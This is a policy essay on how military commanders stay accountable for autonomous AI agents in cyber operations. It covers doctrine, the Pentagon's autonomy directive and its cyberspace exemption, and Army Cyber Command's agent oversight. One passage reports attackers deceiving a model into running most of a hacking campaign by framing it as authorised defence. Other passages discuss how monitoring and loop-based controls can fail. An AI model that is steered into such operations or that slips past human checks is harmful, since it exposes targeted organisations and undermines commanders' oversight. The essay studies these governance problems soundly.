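# Commanders' accountability for autonomous military cyber operations

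## What a commander answers for when a machine acts in cyberspace

In an autonomous cyber operation, software chooses and carries out actions in or through computer networks without a person approving each one. Armed forces have used simple forms of such software for years, mostly to defend their own networks. They now want to use AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they find. Military law and discipline still hold a person responsible for the results. That person is the commander, an officer with legal authority over a unit who has to answer to superiors, and sometimes to a court or a parliament, for what the unit does. This arrangement assumes that the commander understands the software well enough to direct it and to stop it, which is no longer a safe assumption with AI agents.

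### Command and delegation

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), the basic doctrine for Australian officers, defines command as the authority an officer lawfully holds over subordinates because of rank or appointment. With that authority comes responsibility for accomplishing the mission, looking after the people in the unit and keeping its operations lawful. Command also means deciding what subordinates will and will not do, and an officer who had the responsibility without the authority or the power to decide would be a scapegoat.

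No officer can make every decision in a large unit, so commanders delegate by letting subordinates take certain actions in their name. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), commanders may divide authority and responsibility among their subordinates and hold them responsible for their actions, but commanders keep overall responsibility for everything the command "does or fails to do". Delegation therefore makes the subordinate answerable without relieving the commander. If a captain gives a sergeant a job and the sergeant botches it, the captain can discipline the sergeant, and the colonel can still remove the captain.

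The reason for the rule is that an officer owes accountability in return for authority. A commander who delegates a task can take it back, and so keeps both the authority and the duty to answer for its use. Otherwise an officer could escape blame for a bad order by having someone else carry it out. The Australian Defence Force gives its officers the example of a 2017 US raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died, an aircraft was lost, and there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. The general leading US Central Command, several levels above the people on the ground, accepted responsibility at a public hearing.

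Under the Australian doctrine, commanders have to answer for whatever goes wrong in their unit, even if they knew nothing about it, had no part in it and were not to blame. Yet the same text says a person can be responsible only if they have the power and ability to do what the job demands. These two statements seldom conflict in human units, because an officer who did not know about a problem could usually have found out, but they may well conflict when a unit uses software that nobody in it can fully inspect.

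Being accountable in this sense rarely leads to a trial. The Australian doctrine attributes most failures to misunderstood expectations or missing skills, which punishment does not fix. Command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for subordinates' crimes, applies only under much stricter conditions.

### Defensive and offensive operations

The Pentagon defines a cyberspace operation as one that uses cyber capabilities mainly to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Offensive operations project power by applying force in cyberspace, for example by disabling the computers of an enemy's air defences. Defensive operations protect the Pentagon's networks or other friendly ones. The Congressional Research Service (2023) counts both passive and active measures as defence, and some of them take place outside the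 Pentagon's networks.

According to The Lightning Press' *Cyberspace Operations*, a commercial handbook on US doctrine, standing orders cover routine security and the first response to an intrusion, while action in foreign networks needs a separate authority for the mission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014) records that offensive cyber operations require an execute order, as do offensive operations by land, sea or air.

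In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) suggest that offensive tools are easier for a commander to answer for than defensive software that pursues attackers into their own networks. Offensive tools are generally built for a single use, so lawyers can study the target and the likely effects in some detail beforehand. The defensive software has to identify the threat, find its source and choose a response, possibly without anyone knowing in advance whether the law of war will apply at that moment. This was a fair judgment about purpose-built tools, but it would be weaker for a general AI agent that works out its method of attack as it goes, since the lawyers would have much less to study.

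### From script to agent

The simplest cyber tool is a fixed script, a list of instructions such as "if this happens, do A; otherwise do B". Tim McFarland, in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, imagines a weapon that carries a description of a type of enemy database, scans a network and damages whatever matches. The programmers chose the targets in advance and the program only checks for matches, although the weapon appears to choose the targets itself.

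More elaborate software chooses some of its steps as it runs. In a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, self-directing security programs had to work out during play which flaws to repair, which rivals to attack and what to attack them with. An AI agent's steps are even less fixed in advance, because its model learned its behaviour from data and nobody wrote that behaviour as a list of rules. McFarland draws no sharp line between automatic and autonomous systems, but he observes that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot reasonably foresee the exact sequence of steps it will take. The degree of autonomy can also vary within one program, which might search a network by itself but wait for permission before changing anything.

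Whether software must wait for permission depends on how people supervise it, which is usually described in terms of a loop. With a person in the loop, someone approves each action before the software takes it. With a person on the loop, the software acts unless someone watching it intervenes. When software acts alone, nobody approves its actions or watches to intervene while it runs, although people still chose its goal and limits.

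Supervision and predictability are different things. Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, manipulated the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant without live instructions from its makers. But they had decided beforehand what sort of equipment it would sabotage, so its behaviour at the target was about as predictable as a worm's can be. By contrast, if a sergeant approves every command an AI agent runs on a military network, the agent is closely supervised, but the sergeant has a fairly poor idea of what it will propose next.

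The speed of cyber operations pushes armed forces towards less supervision. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, describes a US defensive system called Tutelage that inspects three million packets (the small units in which data travels) per second on an unclassified Pentagon system. Nobody could approve the decisions about each packet one at a time. Liivoja and Väljataga conclude more generally that a human second-guessing every step would defeat the purpose of autonomy. They add that a person still decides whether to use a particular system in particular circumstances, and can be responsible for that decision.

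### Why commanders need to understand the machine

A commander can "understand" an AI agent in three different senses. One is knowing, in general, what the agent does well, how often it fails and on which tasks. Another is predicting its effects in a given network. The third is explaining afterward why it took a particular action.

A commander can understand a system's capabilities and limits and still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular operation. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), who learned command in the US military and now runs AI agents as a hobby, suggests that commanders read the published task results of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models, the way they would read a subordinate's qualification record. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in six attempts out of six, but failed twice at a ten-second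 task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who had studied the results would know the model's capabilities and limits better than most people do, but would still have little idea what it would do inside an enemy's logistics network.

Which sense matters depends on why the commander needs to know, and there are four reasons.

**Judging lawfulness before acting.** The law of armed conflict has three main rules for targeting. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the rule of precautions, they must take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to check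 the target, choosing the means that do the least incidental harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

All of this concerns future events, so the commander must be able to predict what the system will do. General knowledge of the system is a basis for that prediction but isn't enough by itself. As Filler explains in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, the law doesn't require a weapon to have intentions of its own, but the commander must be able to reasonably foresee what it will do.

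That is a lot to ask in networks. In *Cyber C2*, the Australian defence scientists Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty to how varied connected systems are, how easily people change them and how fast they run. They note that even teams defending their own side's network can make a small change that temporarily disables a critical service or permanently loses data. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) similarly warns that in war, military activity in networks can have significant unintended and incidental effects.

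**Keeping the action within the mission and the orders.** An action can be lawful and still be unwanted. Suppose an agent has orders to map an enemy network and on the way copies files from a server that belongs to an allied government. It may have broken no rule of war, but the commander will still have to answer for it. Salmond and colleagues describe command as the expression of intent, and control as carrying out, monitoring and correcting an operation against that intent. They also explain that the limits of a commander's authority are hard to draw in networks, because a junior commander's authority normally covers a particular area for a particular time, whereas cyber operations typically cross jurisdictions and their effects can last.

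Here the commander mostly needs to know the agent's capabilities and limits, such as whether it keeps to a restriction written in plain English and how often it drifts from its instructions on a long task. The commander also needs to do some prediction, because the same instruction can lead to quite different outcomes in different networks.

**Stopping or correcting it.** The commander again needs to know the agent's capabilities and limits, specifically how quickly it moves from one step to the next, whether a stop command still reaches it deep inside someone else's network, and whether anyone can undo what it has already done. The commander must also keep predicting what will happen over perhaps the next minute, which is difficult because feedback is scarce. According to the edition of US doctrine that the Federation of American Scientists summarised in 2014, the first effects of a cyber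 operation are often subtle. Salmond and colleagues report that assessing the damage is difficult and that the missing feedback makes it hard for a commander to control what follows. A person on the loop who cannot see what is happening has no real oversight of the agent.

**Explaining it to superiors and elected leaders.** This is the only part of a commander's accountability that depends mainly on explanation after the event, and good records help a great deal. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a human being to answer for the consequences. He thinks machines may even help, since they can record which options they rejected, which people under fire do badly.

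That seems right but incomplete, because an agent can be fully traceable afterwards and still be unpredictable beforehand. Traceability would then help the commander explain an attack that should never have started, but not prevent it.

Elected leaders are at the far end of this chain and have the least information. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that legislatures already struggle to learn the facts of cyber operations, often after the operations are over, and that autonomous tools could carry a state into a serious confrontation without advance notice. She also expects influence within governments to shift from foreign, intelligence and justice ministries towards defence ministries. Deeks is writing about the decision to go to war, not the discipline of officers, but whatever ministers and legislators learn about a machine's action has to come first from someone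 in the chain of command who can explain it.

### The authority gap

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a gap is opening between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but he objects that it provides no mechanism for meeting that requirement. The directive exempts cyberspace systems, though his argument would apply to them at least as strongly.

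His argument has three parts, the simplest of which concerns delay. If the software acts by default while a person reviews at human speed, he argues, anything it finishes before the person can react was, in practice, done without authority. The commander is then responsible for the consequences without having made the decision.

Scanning a machine, opening a file and moving to the next machine may each look permissible. The harm comes from the sequence, so checking each action separately will miss it.

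Lastly, an enemy can manipulate the software with false claims. Oktenli cites an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers tricked a model into treating their operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of a campaign targeting roughly thirty organisations, with humans stepping in at only a handful of points.

He proposes building the commander's authority into the system. A mechanism outside the AI model, where persuasion cannot affect it, would check permission at the moment of action. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if no approval came. Its autonomy would depend on the target, so the software could act alone when the stakes were low and the effects reversible, but a person would decide when the harm could be irreversible. He wants pauses only for high-stakes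 actions, which limits the loss of speed. Judging the stakes is the harder problem, because in a network where a small change can take down a critical service, the software may be unable to identify an action as high-stakes until after taking it.

Filler argues that any accountability gap exists because an institution chose or allowed it, not because the technology created it. Fear, faulty memory and lack of time have always made human decisions under stress opaque, he says, yet armed forces have still held commanders responsible. The captain of a US warship loses her command if her crew negligently causes a collision, even if she was asleep in her cabin. Likewise, a commander who delegates execution to a lieutenant or a program remains responsible. On this view, commanders exercise their judgment earlier, during planning, when they define the targets and set the limits.

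Filler has the stronger argument about who answers, and Oktenli does not really disagree. Oktenli also overstates the point about delay. If a commander has approved a class of actions in advance, an action in that class is authorized however fast it happens, much as a sentry's shot is under standing orders. But advance approval covers only what the commander had in mind when giving it. An agent may exceed that approval without breaking any of its rules if it combines permitted steps into serious harm, or if an enemy has manipulated it into pursuing a different mission.

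Autonomous agents also differ from human subordinates in ways that matter for accountability. Commanders cannot read a lieutenant's mind, but they can rely on training, which Salmond and colleagues describe as reducing the variety of a group of individuals until one person can direct them. The U.S. Army also allows commanders to hold subordinates responsible for what they do, so a lieutenant can face personal consequences for a mistake. Nichols, who strongly favors calling AI agents subordinates, concedes that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable when ordered into a position, so the commander has to own every authority and every risk. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* instead treats such software as a tool in human hands. The choice of label changes little for the commander, because in either case nobody else is answerable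 for the result, except perhaps whoever built the system or set it up.

Oktenli and Filler disagree most about how much the commander must understand. Oktenli would let a unit field a black box, a system it cannot fully inspect, as long as an outside layer governs what the system may do. Filler is confident that responsibility survives when a machine acts, but he holds that a system people cannot reliably understand in a given setting may not lawfully or ethically be used there, however capable it is, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be the better choice. Taken literally, Filler's more demanding position would keep many of today's AI agents out of any network their commander could not already describe in some detail.

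## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and its exemption for cyberspace

Since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has set US policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It addresses the two concerns Oktenli and Filler raised, whether the people in charge can foresee what a machine will do and whether they can stop it. But both the 2012 and 2023 versions exempt cyberspace, so the directive's requirements do not apply to software that operates in computer networks.

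Commanders of cyber forces still need an order from above before an offensive operation, and the law of armed conflict binds them as it binds any other officer. The exemption mainly removed rules about knowing what the tool will do, which is different from having permission for the operation.

### What the directive requires

*United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Danzin's teaching case on the ICRC's website, reproduces definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself towards the aircraft a pilot picked out is semi-autonomous.

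The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), sets requirements to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks something nobody meant it to attack. The people who design and test the weapon must do most of this work. They must build it to finish an engagement in the time its commander intended, and to break off or ask for further instructions if it can't. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off by a clear procedure.

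Testers then have to try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If anyone changes the weapon after its first operational tests, it must be tested again. The testers must identify every new operating state the change has created and any change in how the weapon moves between states, and test each new state. This suits a missile battery, whose engineers can list its states (searching, tracking, firing and so on). It would be very hard for an AI agent, which has no such list.

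Commanders and operators have fewer and more general duties. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a force may fire. The heads of the combatant commands, who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must use each weapon as it was designed, tested and approved to be used.

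The 2012 text also requires the military services to train operators and commanders to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy, including how an enemy might interfere with it. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a commander to understand the weapon. But the duty to provide training falls on the services, and a commander who ignored the training would not obviously have breached it. The training also need only cover what the weapon does well and badly. Predicting its effects in a particular place falls under the general duty of care.

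Some weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. Under the 2012 directive, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, they had to check that the design left room for human judgment, that testing was adequate and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon. Three groups of weapons were exempt from this review: semi-autonomous ones, supervised ones that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and ones that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some kinds of jamming. The deputy secretary could waive most of the review in an urgent military need, but not the legal part. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* records that legislators have since drafted a requirement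 to notify Congress of such waivers.

The 2023 version kept this structure. The Department of Defense said it updated the directive partly because the department and the world had changed over a decade, and partly because its rules require it to reissue directives within set periods. The new text requires a weapon to stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit, and senior reviewers must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. It also adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the department set up a working group at the same time to help with the senior reviews.

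### How much judgment is appropriate

In its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ..." over the use of force. A 2024 Congressional Research Service primer, which Danzin also reproduces, explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A person does not have to approve every shot, though readers often take the phrase to mean that.

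So a ship's captain who switches on an automatic missile defence for a particular hour in a particular stretch of sea has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the system then picks every target itself. Whether that was enough judgment depends on the circumstances. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the primer, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says the right level of judgment can vary between weapons, domains of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

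Oktenli complained that the directive provides no mechanism for meeting this standard. That is a bit unfair, because the rules on testing, controls and senior review are mechanisms of a sort, but they all operate before the fighting starts. Once the weapon is running, the directive relies on the weapon's ability to break off or request help, and on an operator who can switch it off. An officer later accused of exercising too little judgment can reply that the level was appropriate to the situation, and the directive gives investigators no fixed measure for checking that claim.

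### The exemption

The 2012 directive exempted "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". In 2023 the Pentagon shortened this to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The newer wording may be slightly broader because it no longer ties the exemption to cyberspace operations, but the practical difference is probably small. Both versions list other exemptions, including mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles.

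The exemption depends on the means of attack, regardless of the harm. The directive covers force of any kind, lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic. It applies to an autonomous jammer that blinds an enemy radar, but not to an AI agent that blinds the same radar by breaking into its computer. Read literally, the exemption would also cover an agent that seized control of an enemy missile battery and fired its missiles, even though the resulting force would be kinetic.

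Neither version gives a reason next to the exemption, so the reasons have to be inferred. Three seem plausible.

One possible reason for the exemption is that cyber operations already had their own approval system. Offensive operations need an execute order, and a classified presidential memorandum governs who may launch them. A second set of senior reviewers might therefore have looked redundant, although their task would be different. An execute order authorises an operation against a target, whereas the directive's reviewers examine a type of weapon and whether people can control it.

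Speed is the weakest of the three possible reasons for the exemption. Network defence has to run faster than people can think, but so does missile defence, and the directive has always let supervised systems intercept sudden or massed attacks without a person approving each shot. Since the directive never required a person in the loop, its drafters did not need to exempt cyberspace to let systems there act without one.

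The remaining reason, which has some merit, is that the directive's concepts fit networks badly. "Engagement" and "geographic area" have fairly definite meanings for a missile, but much less definite ones for a program that spends three months mapping a network, copies some files and never damages anything. Much of what cyber forces do is closer to spying than to attack, and since 2023 the directive has in any case excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons. This poor fit is a reason to write a separate rule for cyberspace, but it doesn't justify exempting an agent built to destroy things from the requirement of realistic testing.

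Recent criticism of the directive has mostly concerned weapons in the physical world. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, objects that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and considers this a critical gap as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. The objection is stronger in cyberspace, where the directive's definitions do not apply. Deeks's worry about poorly informed legislators also applies here, because the exemption leaves them without a published standard to hold the Pentagon to.

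Deleting the exemption would change senior review less than critics might hope. The 2012 text allowed non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment without that review, and much offensive hacking would arguably fit that description. Deletion would affect testing and training more, because the services would have to show that an agent behaves as expected against a capable enemy, give its operators controls they can understand, and teach commanders its limits.

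### The rules that remain

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack regardless of the tool used. It requires more understanding from commanders than the other rules do, because they have to foresee an attack's effects to comply with it. But it doesn't specify how they should acquire this foresight, and it sets no standard for testing or training. It also governs only conduct connected with an armed conflict, so it doesn't cover the many cyber operations that states carry out in peacetime.

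The exemption also leaves in place weapons reviews, the legal examinations a state makes before fielding a weapon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 did not create these reviews. It refers to separate directives on acquisition and the law of war for the legal review of an autonomous weapon, and those apply independently of it. The lawyers, rather than the commander, need to understand the system. The commander receives their conclusion, perhaps with conditions, and can comply without knowing much about how they reached it.

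The Pentagon's AI principles come closest to filling the gap. The secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020, and they require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability requires the department to ensure that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of the methods for using it. Governability calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Both principles apply to the department's AI capabilities in general, so the exemption in the weapons directive does not remove cyber agents from their scope. The traceability principle does not specify who counts as "relevant personnel". Engineers certainly do, but it is unclear whether commanders do.

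It is unclear whether these principles survived the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. The 2023 directive, the latest public version, makes them binding for the weapons it covers, but it exempts cyberspace. The department's conduct since then suggests that it sees the law as the main limit on its use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, recount how the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An official who sees the law as the main limit could leave the principles formally in force but give them little weight.

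The main instrument for approving offensive operations is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which governs which agencies can launch cyber operations and how the government authorises them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). The memorandum is classified. Four people familiar with the matter told the outlet that the White House planned to re-examine it, and the result, if there is one, does not appear to be public either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an officer who proposes an operation must disclose that an AI agent will choose the steps, or must show any knowledge of how the agent behaves. An approving official might well ask hard questions about the software, but no published rule requires it.

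In practice, much depends on what cyber forces decide for themselves. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, said that existing military rules cover the danger of hitting hospitals or schools. He also said that his people test whether a model does what they tell it, and that the command would never release a tool with no human in the loop. These commitments are sensible and he may well keep them, but a successor could drop them without amending any published rule.

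Novotny is also building systems that let operators swap one AI model for another, regardless of who made them. For a weapon under Directive 3000.09, such a swap after the first operational tests would count as a change to the system and require more testing. In cyberspace, the command can decide how much retesting a new model needs. What a commander has learned about how one model drifts or fails may be wrong for its replacement.

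### The 2026 memorandum and two missing texts

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It ordered the defense secretary to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update is supposed to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention the cyberspace exemption, so it does not require the Pentagon to keep or remove it.

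Horowitz used to direct the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review under the directive. He noted that people had expected an update and thought one made sense given the pace of technical change. But he thought everything depended on its content, which nobody outside the Pentagon yet knew. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update posed to US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

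The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update and kept it internal, unlike in 2012, when it cleared the directive for public release. The latest public version, from 2023, still contains the exemption. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with its plans for autonomous forces. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on preparations for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

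Even without the update, NSPM-11 has some bearing on cyber agents because it has no exemption for cyberspace. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed, which is roughly the standard of a human on the loop. An agent that spends a week inside an enemy network without communicating would have trouble meeting that standard.

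The four qualities overlap with the 2020 principles on reliability and control, but none matches the older principle that people should understand the technology. The memorandum addresses that through education instead. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop and implement a curriculum to keep relevant personnel informed about what current AI can and cannot do. This would improve general knowledge of AI, but it would be less useful to an officer who has to predict what a particular agent will do in a particular network.

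Horowitz reads the memorandum as making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI, and he welcomes this. The memorandum's sentence about commanders is narrower. It makes them accountable for "these obligations", which in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. If a commander's AI agent wrecked a foreign hospital's computers, the commander would have to answer under ordinary military rules, as before, and this sentence would add little to that accountability.

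Another clause of the memorandum may matter more to commanders. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This has a good military reason, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon in the middle of a war. But it also means that a developer who noticed an agent misbehaving could not shut it down without the government's approval, so the people in the chain of command have an even greater duty to notice the misbehavior and stop it.

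The second missing text is the Pentagon's new cyber strategy, its first since 2023. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported on 2 September that the strategy was days from publication, along with an action plan of about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. No public text seems to have followed, so the strategy's treatment of autonomy is unknown. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary whose office is writing the strategy, promised in June that it would contain a "very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force.

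Her own comments on autonomy have been more tentative. Sutton said in a July speech, *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (2026), that defenders must move from human speed to machine speed and can no longer spend hours or days working out what an alert means. But she listed autonomous cyber defence among the problems her department was still thinking about, and asked how to ensure that it protects systems reliably without creating new risks inside them. She also wanted governance structures that would let the department adopt such tools quickly and responsibly, but did not describe any.

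Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is in charge of defending the Pentagon's networks, was more specific in November. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports his argument that the military has to run its defensive operations "agentically" or fall behind attackers who use AI. He asked his audience to imagine automating a single configuration change on their own networks and to think about the second- and third-order effects. His answer was to standardise the networks, so that defenders have enough visibility to keep control of what the software does. An agent's effects should be easier to predict on a simpler network, even if the agent itself is still poorly understood. But the Pentagon can only standardise networks it runs, and an officer who sends an agent into an enemy's network has to take that network as it is.

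## How US Army Cyber Command decides what its AI agents may do alone

US Army Cyber Command runs and defends the Army's part of the Pentagon's network and is responsible for attacking enemy networks. Since Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace, the command has had to work out for itself when an AI agent may act without a person checking it. It does not appear to have published a written rule. Most of what outsiders know comes from speeches and interviews that its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, gave between April and October 2026.

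The agents come from Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten soldiers and civilians that the command set up in April. Eubank revealed the group in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. He said it took about 45 days to create agents that mimicked human workflows. He also said the command already had 17 "agentic mission elements", but did not explain how many agents make up an element. Agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day, he said. By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Human teams of that name hunt for intruders on friendly networks.

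### Qualifying for a job

The task force first trains each agent for one work role, the Pentagon's term for a distinct set of cyber tasks and the skills they need. A host analyst, for example, looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank says that an agent has a job qualification record, as a soldier would, and that its training meets the standard set for people. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* adds that an agent needs its qualification approved before it goes on a mission.

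The qualification standard for human cyber staff is public. The Department of War's *An Introduction to DoW Cyber Workforce Management* (2025) describes three levels of proficiency: basic, intermediate and advanced. New staff have nine months to show that they have at least 70 percent of the knowledge their role requires, usually through courses or certificates. Within twelve months they must also pass on-the-job tests that each service designs for itself. Roman's *Enhancing Personnel Development* (2025) reports that Army Cyber Command alone approves the codes that mark a soldier as qualified in a cyber role. But US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above it, had to agree before an Army course could count as training for host analysts, according to U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors* (2025).

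Nobody has said publicly who approves an agent's record, what standard it must meet, or whether US Cyber Command has any role in the decision. If the task force both trains the agents and approves them, it is judging its own work.

The standard is also less suited to AI agents than to people. A test that covers 70 percent of a job works for people because their abilities are correlated. An analyst who can trace a sophisticated intruder, for example, can almost certainly read a timestamp. AI models' abilities are less even, as METR's results showed, so passing a test on most of a role is weaker evidence that an agent can do the rest. The command would need to test far more of the role, many times over, to learn as much about an agent as it learns about a recruit.

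Published evaluations will not help much either, because outside testers mostly study commercial frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command has purposely avoided those models, partly because of their running costs. The command probably had to find out for itself whatever it knows about its agents' strengths and weaknesses.

### The sandbox and the human partner

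After training, the agent works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where its mistakes do no harm outside. People watch what it does, correct it and retrain it, and over time they let it work on the Army's real network. Supervisors can see the most during the sandbox stage because they can, in principle, record every step and repeat a run. They have not said how many runs an agent must complete or how closely the sandbox resembles the real network.

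The Army has found it hard to build a realistic environment for AI. In The BYTE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a magazine issue by soldiers of an Army cyber brigade, First Lieutenant Tadeusz Sikorski describes adding an AI system to a training range as a target for human hackers. Hardware was scarce, so his colleagues used small open-source models, which often lost track of the context and did not reliably follow their standing instructions. They got the system to work by limiting it to two tools and enforcing simple checks on their use. It is unclear whether Task Force Lexington's agents run on similar models. If they do, the sandbox has to catch failures such as an agent forgetting an instruction halfway through a task.

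The command has not said who approves an agent for the real network, or what access the agent then gets. The access matters more than the approver's position, because an agent that can only read logs may waste people's time, but one with administrator privileges can cut off a headquarters.

Each agent on the network has a human partner, who checks its work and retrains it if necessary before the pair moves on to the next task. The agents also check in with the human team every day. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that all work is currently "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". In August, Eubank had said more loosely that people were both in and on the loop.

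Being "in the loop" usually means approving each action in advance, rather than checking in daily. Reviewing the output of a finished task is a weaker safeguard because the agent has already acted. Eubank may have omitted that the partners also approve individual steps, but the speed he described makes this hard to believe. He said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, but gave no details of the task or of how anyone checked the result. If the ratio is right, an agent does roughly three months of an analyst's work between daily check-ins. No partner could redo that much work, so the partner must be looking at samples or summaries.

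Soldiers have already run into this problem with simpler tools. One analyst interviewed in The BYTE used AI to narrow a thousand documents to ten, but recommended that a human eventually read all thousand in case the AI had missed something. That is good advice, but following it would use up most of the time saved.

The partner's information about the network may also come from other AI software. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes NimbusAI, which searches the Army's network data and shows soldiers threats it has already identified. A companion tool lets them ask questions about the data in plain English and turns it into briefings for commanders. An officer checking an agent's conclusion might therefore consult a summary that another model wrote. That creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

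### The governance board

Personnel then watch an agent do each routine task, and a governance board inside the command decides whether the agent may do that task unsupervised or must keep a person in the loop. Ceder quotes Eubank as saying that such decisions come up "daily and weekly" at headquarters. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) describes an AI Governance Board that the command already had in 2025, which began by overseeing a program for reviewing documents. This is presumably the same board, in which case its remit has grown a good deal.

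Deciding by task is sensible because an agent might be excellent at sorting alerts but poor at judging which server a unit can do without. The weakness, as Oktenli pointed out, is that steps that each look harmless can do damage in combination. A board could separately clear an agent to read a configuration, change a setting and restart a machine without considering what happens when the agent does all three on a server that is running an operation.

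The board's membership and criteria are not public. It is unclear whether a lawyer sits on it, what evidence it sees beyond the partners' reports, or whether a permission lapses when someone retrains the agent or replaces its model. It is also unclear whether the board has allowed any agent to work unsupervised yet. Eubank said in October that all work had a human in the loop, which suggests that it had not done so by then.

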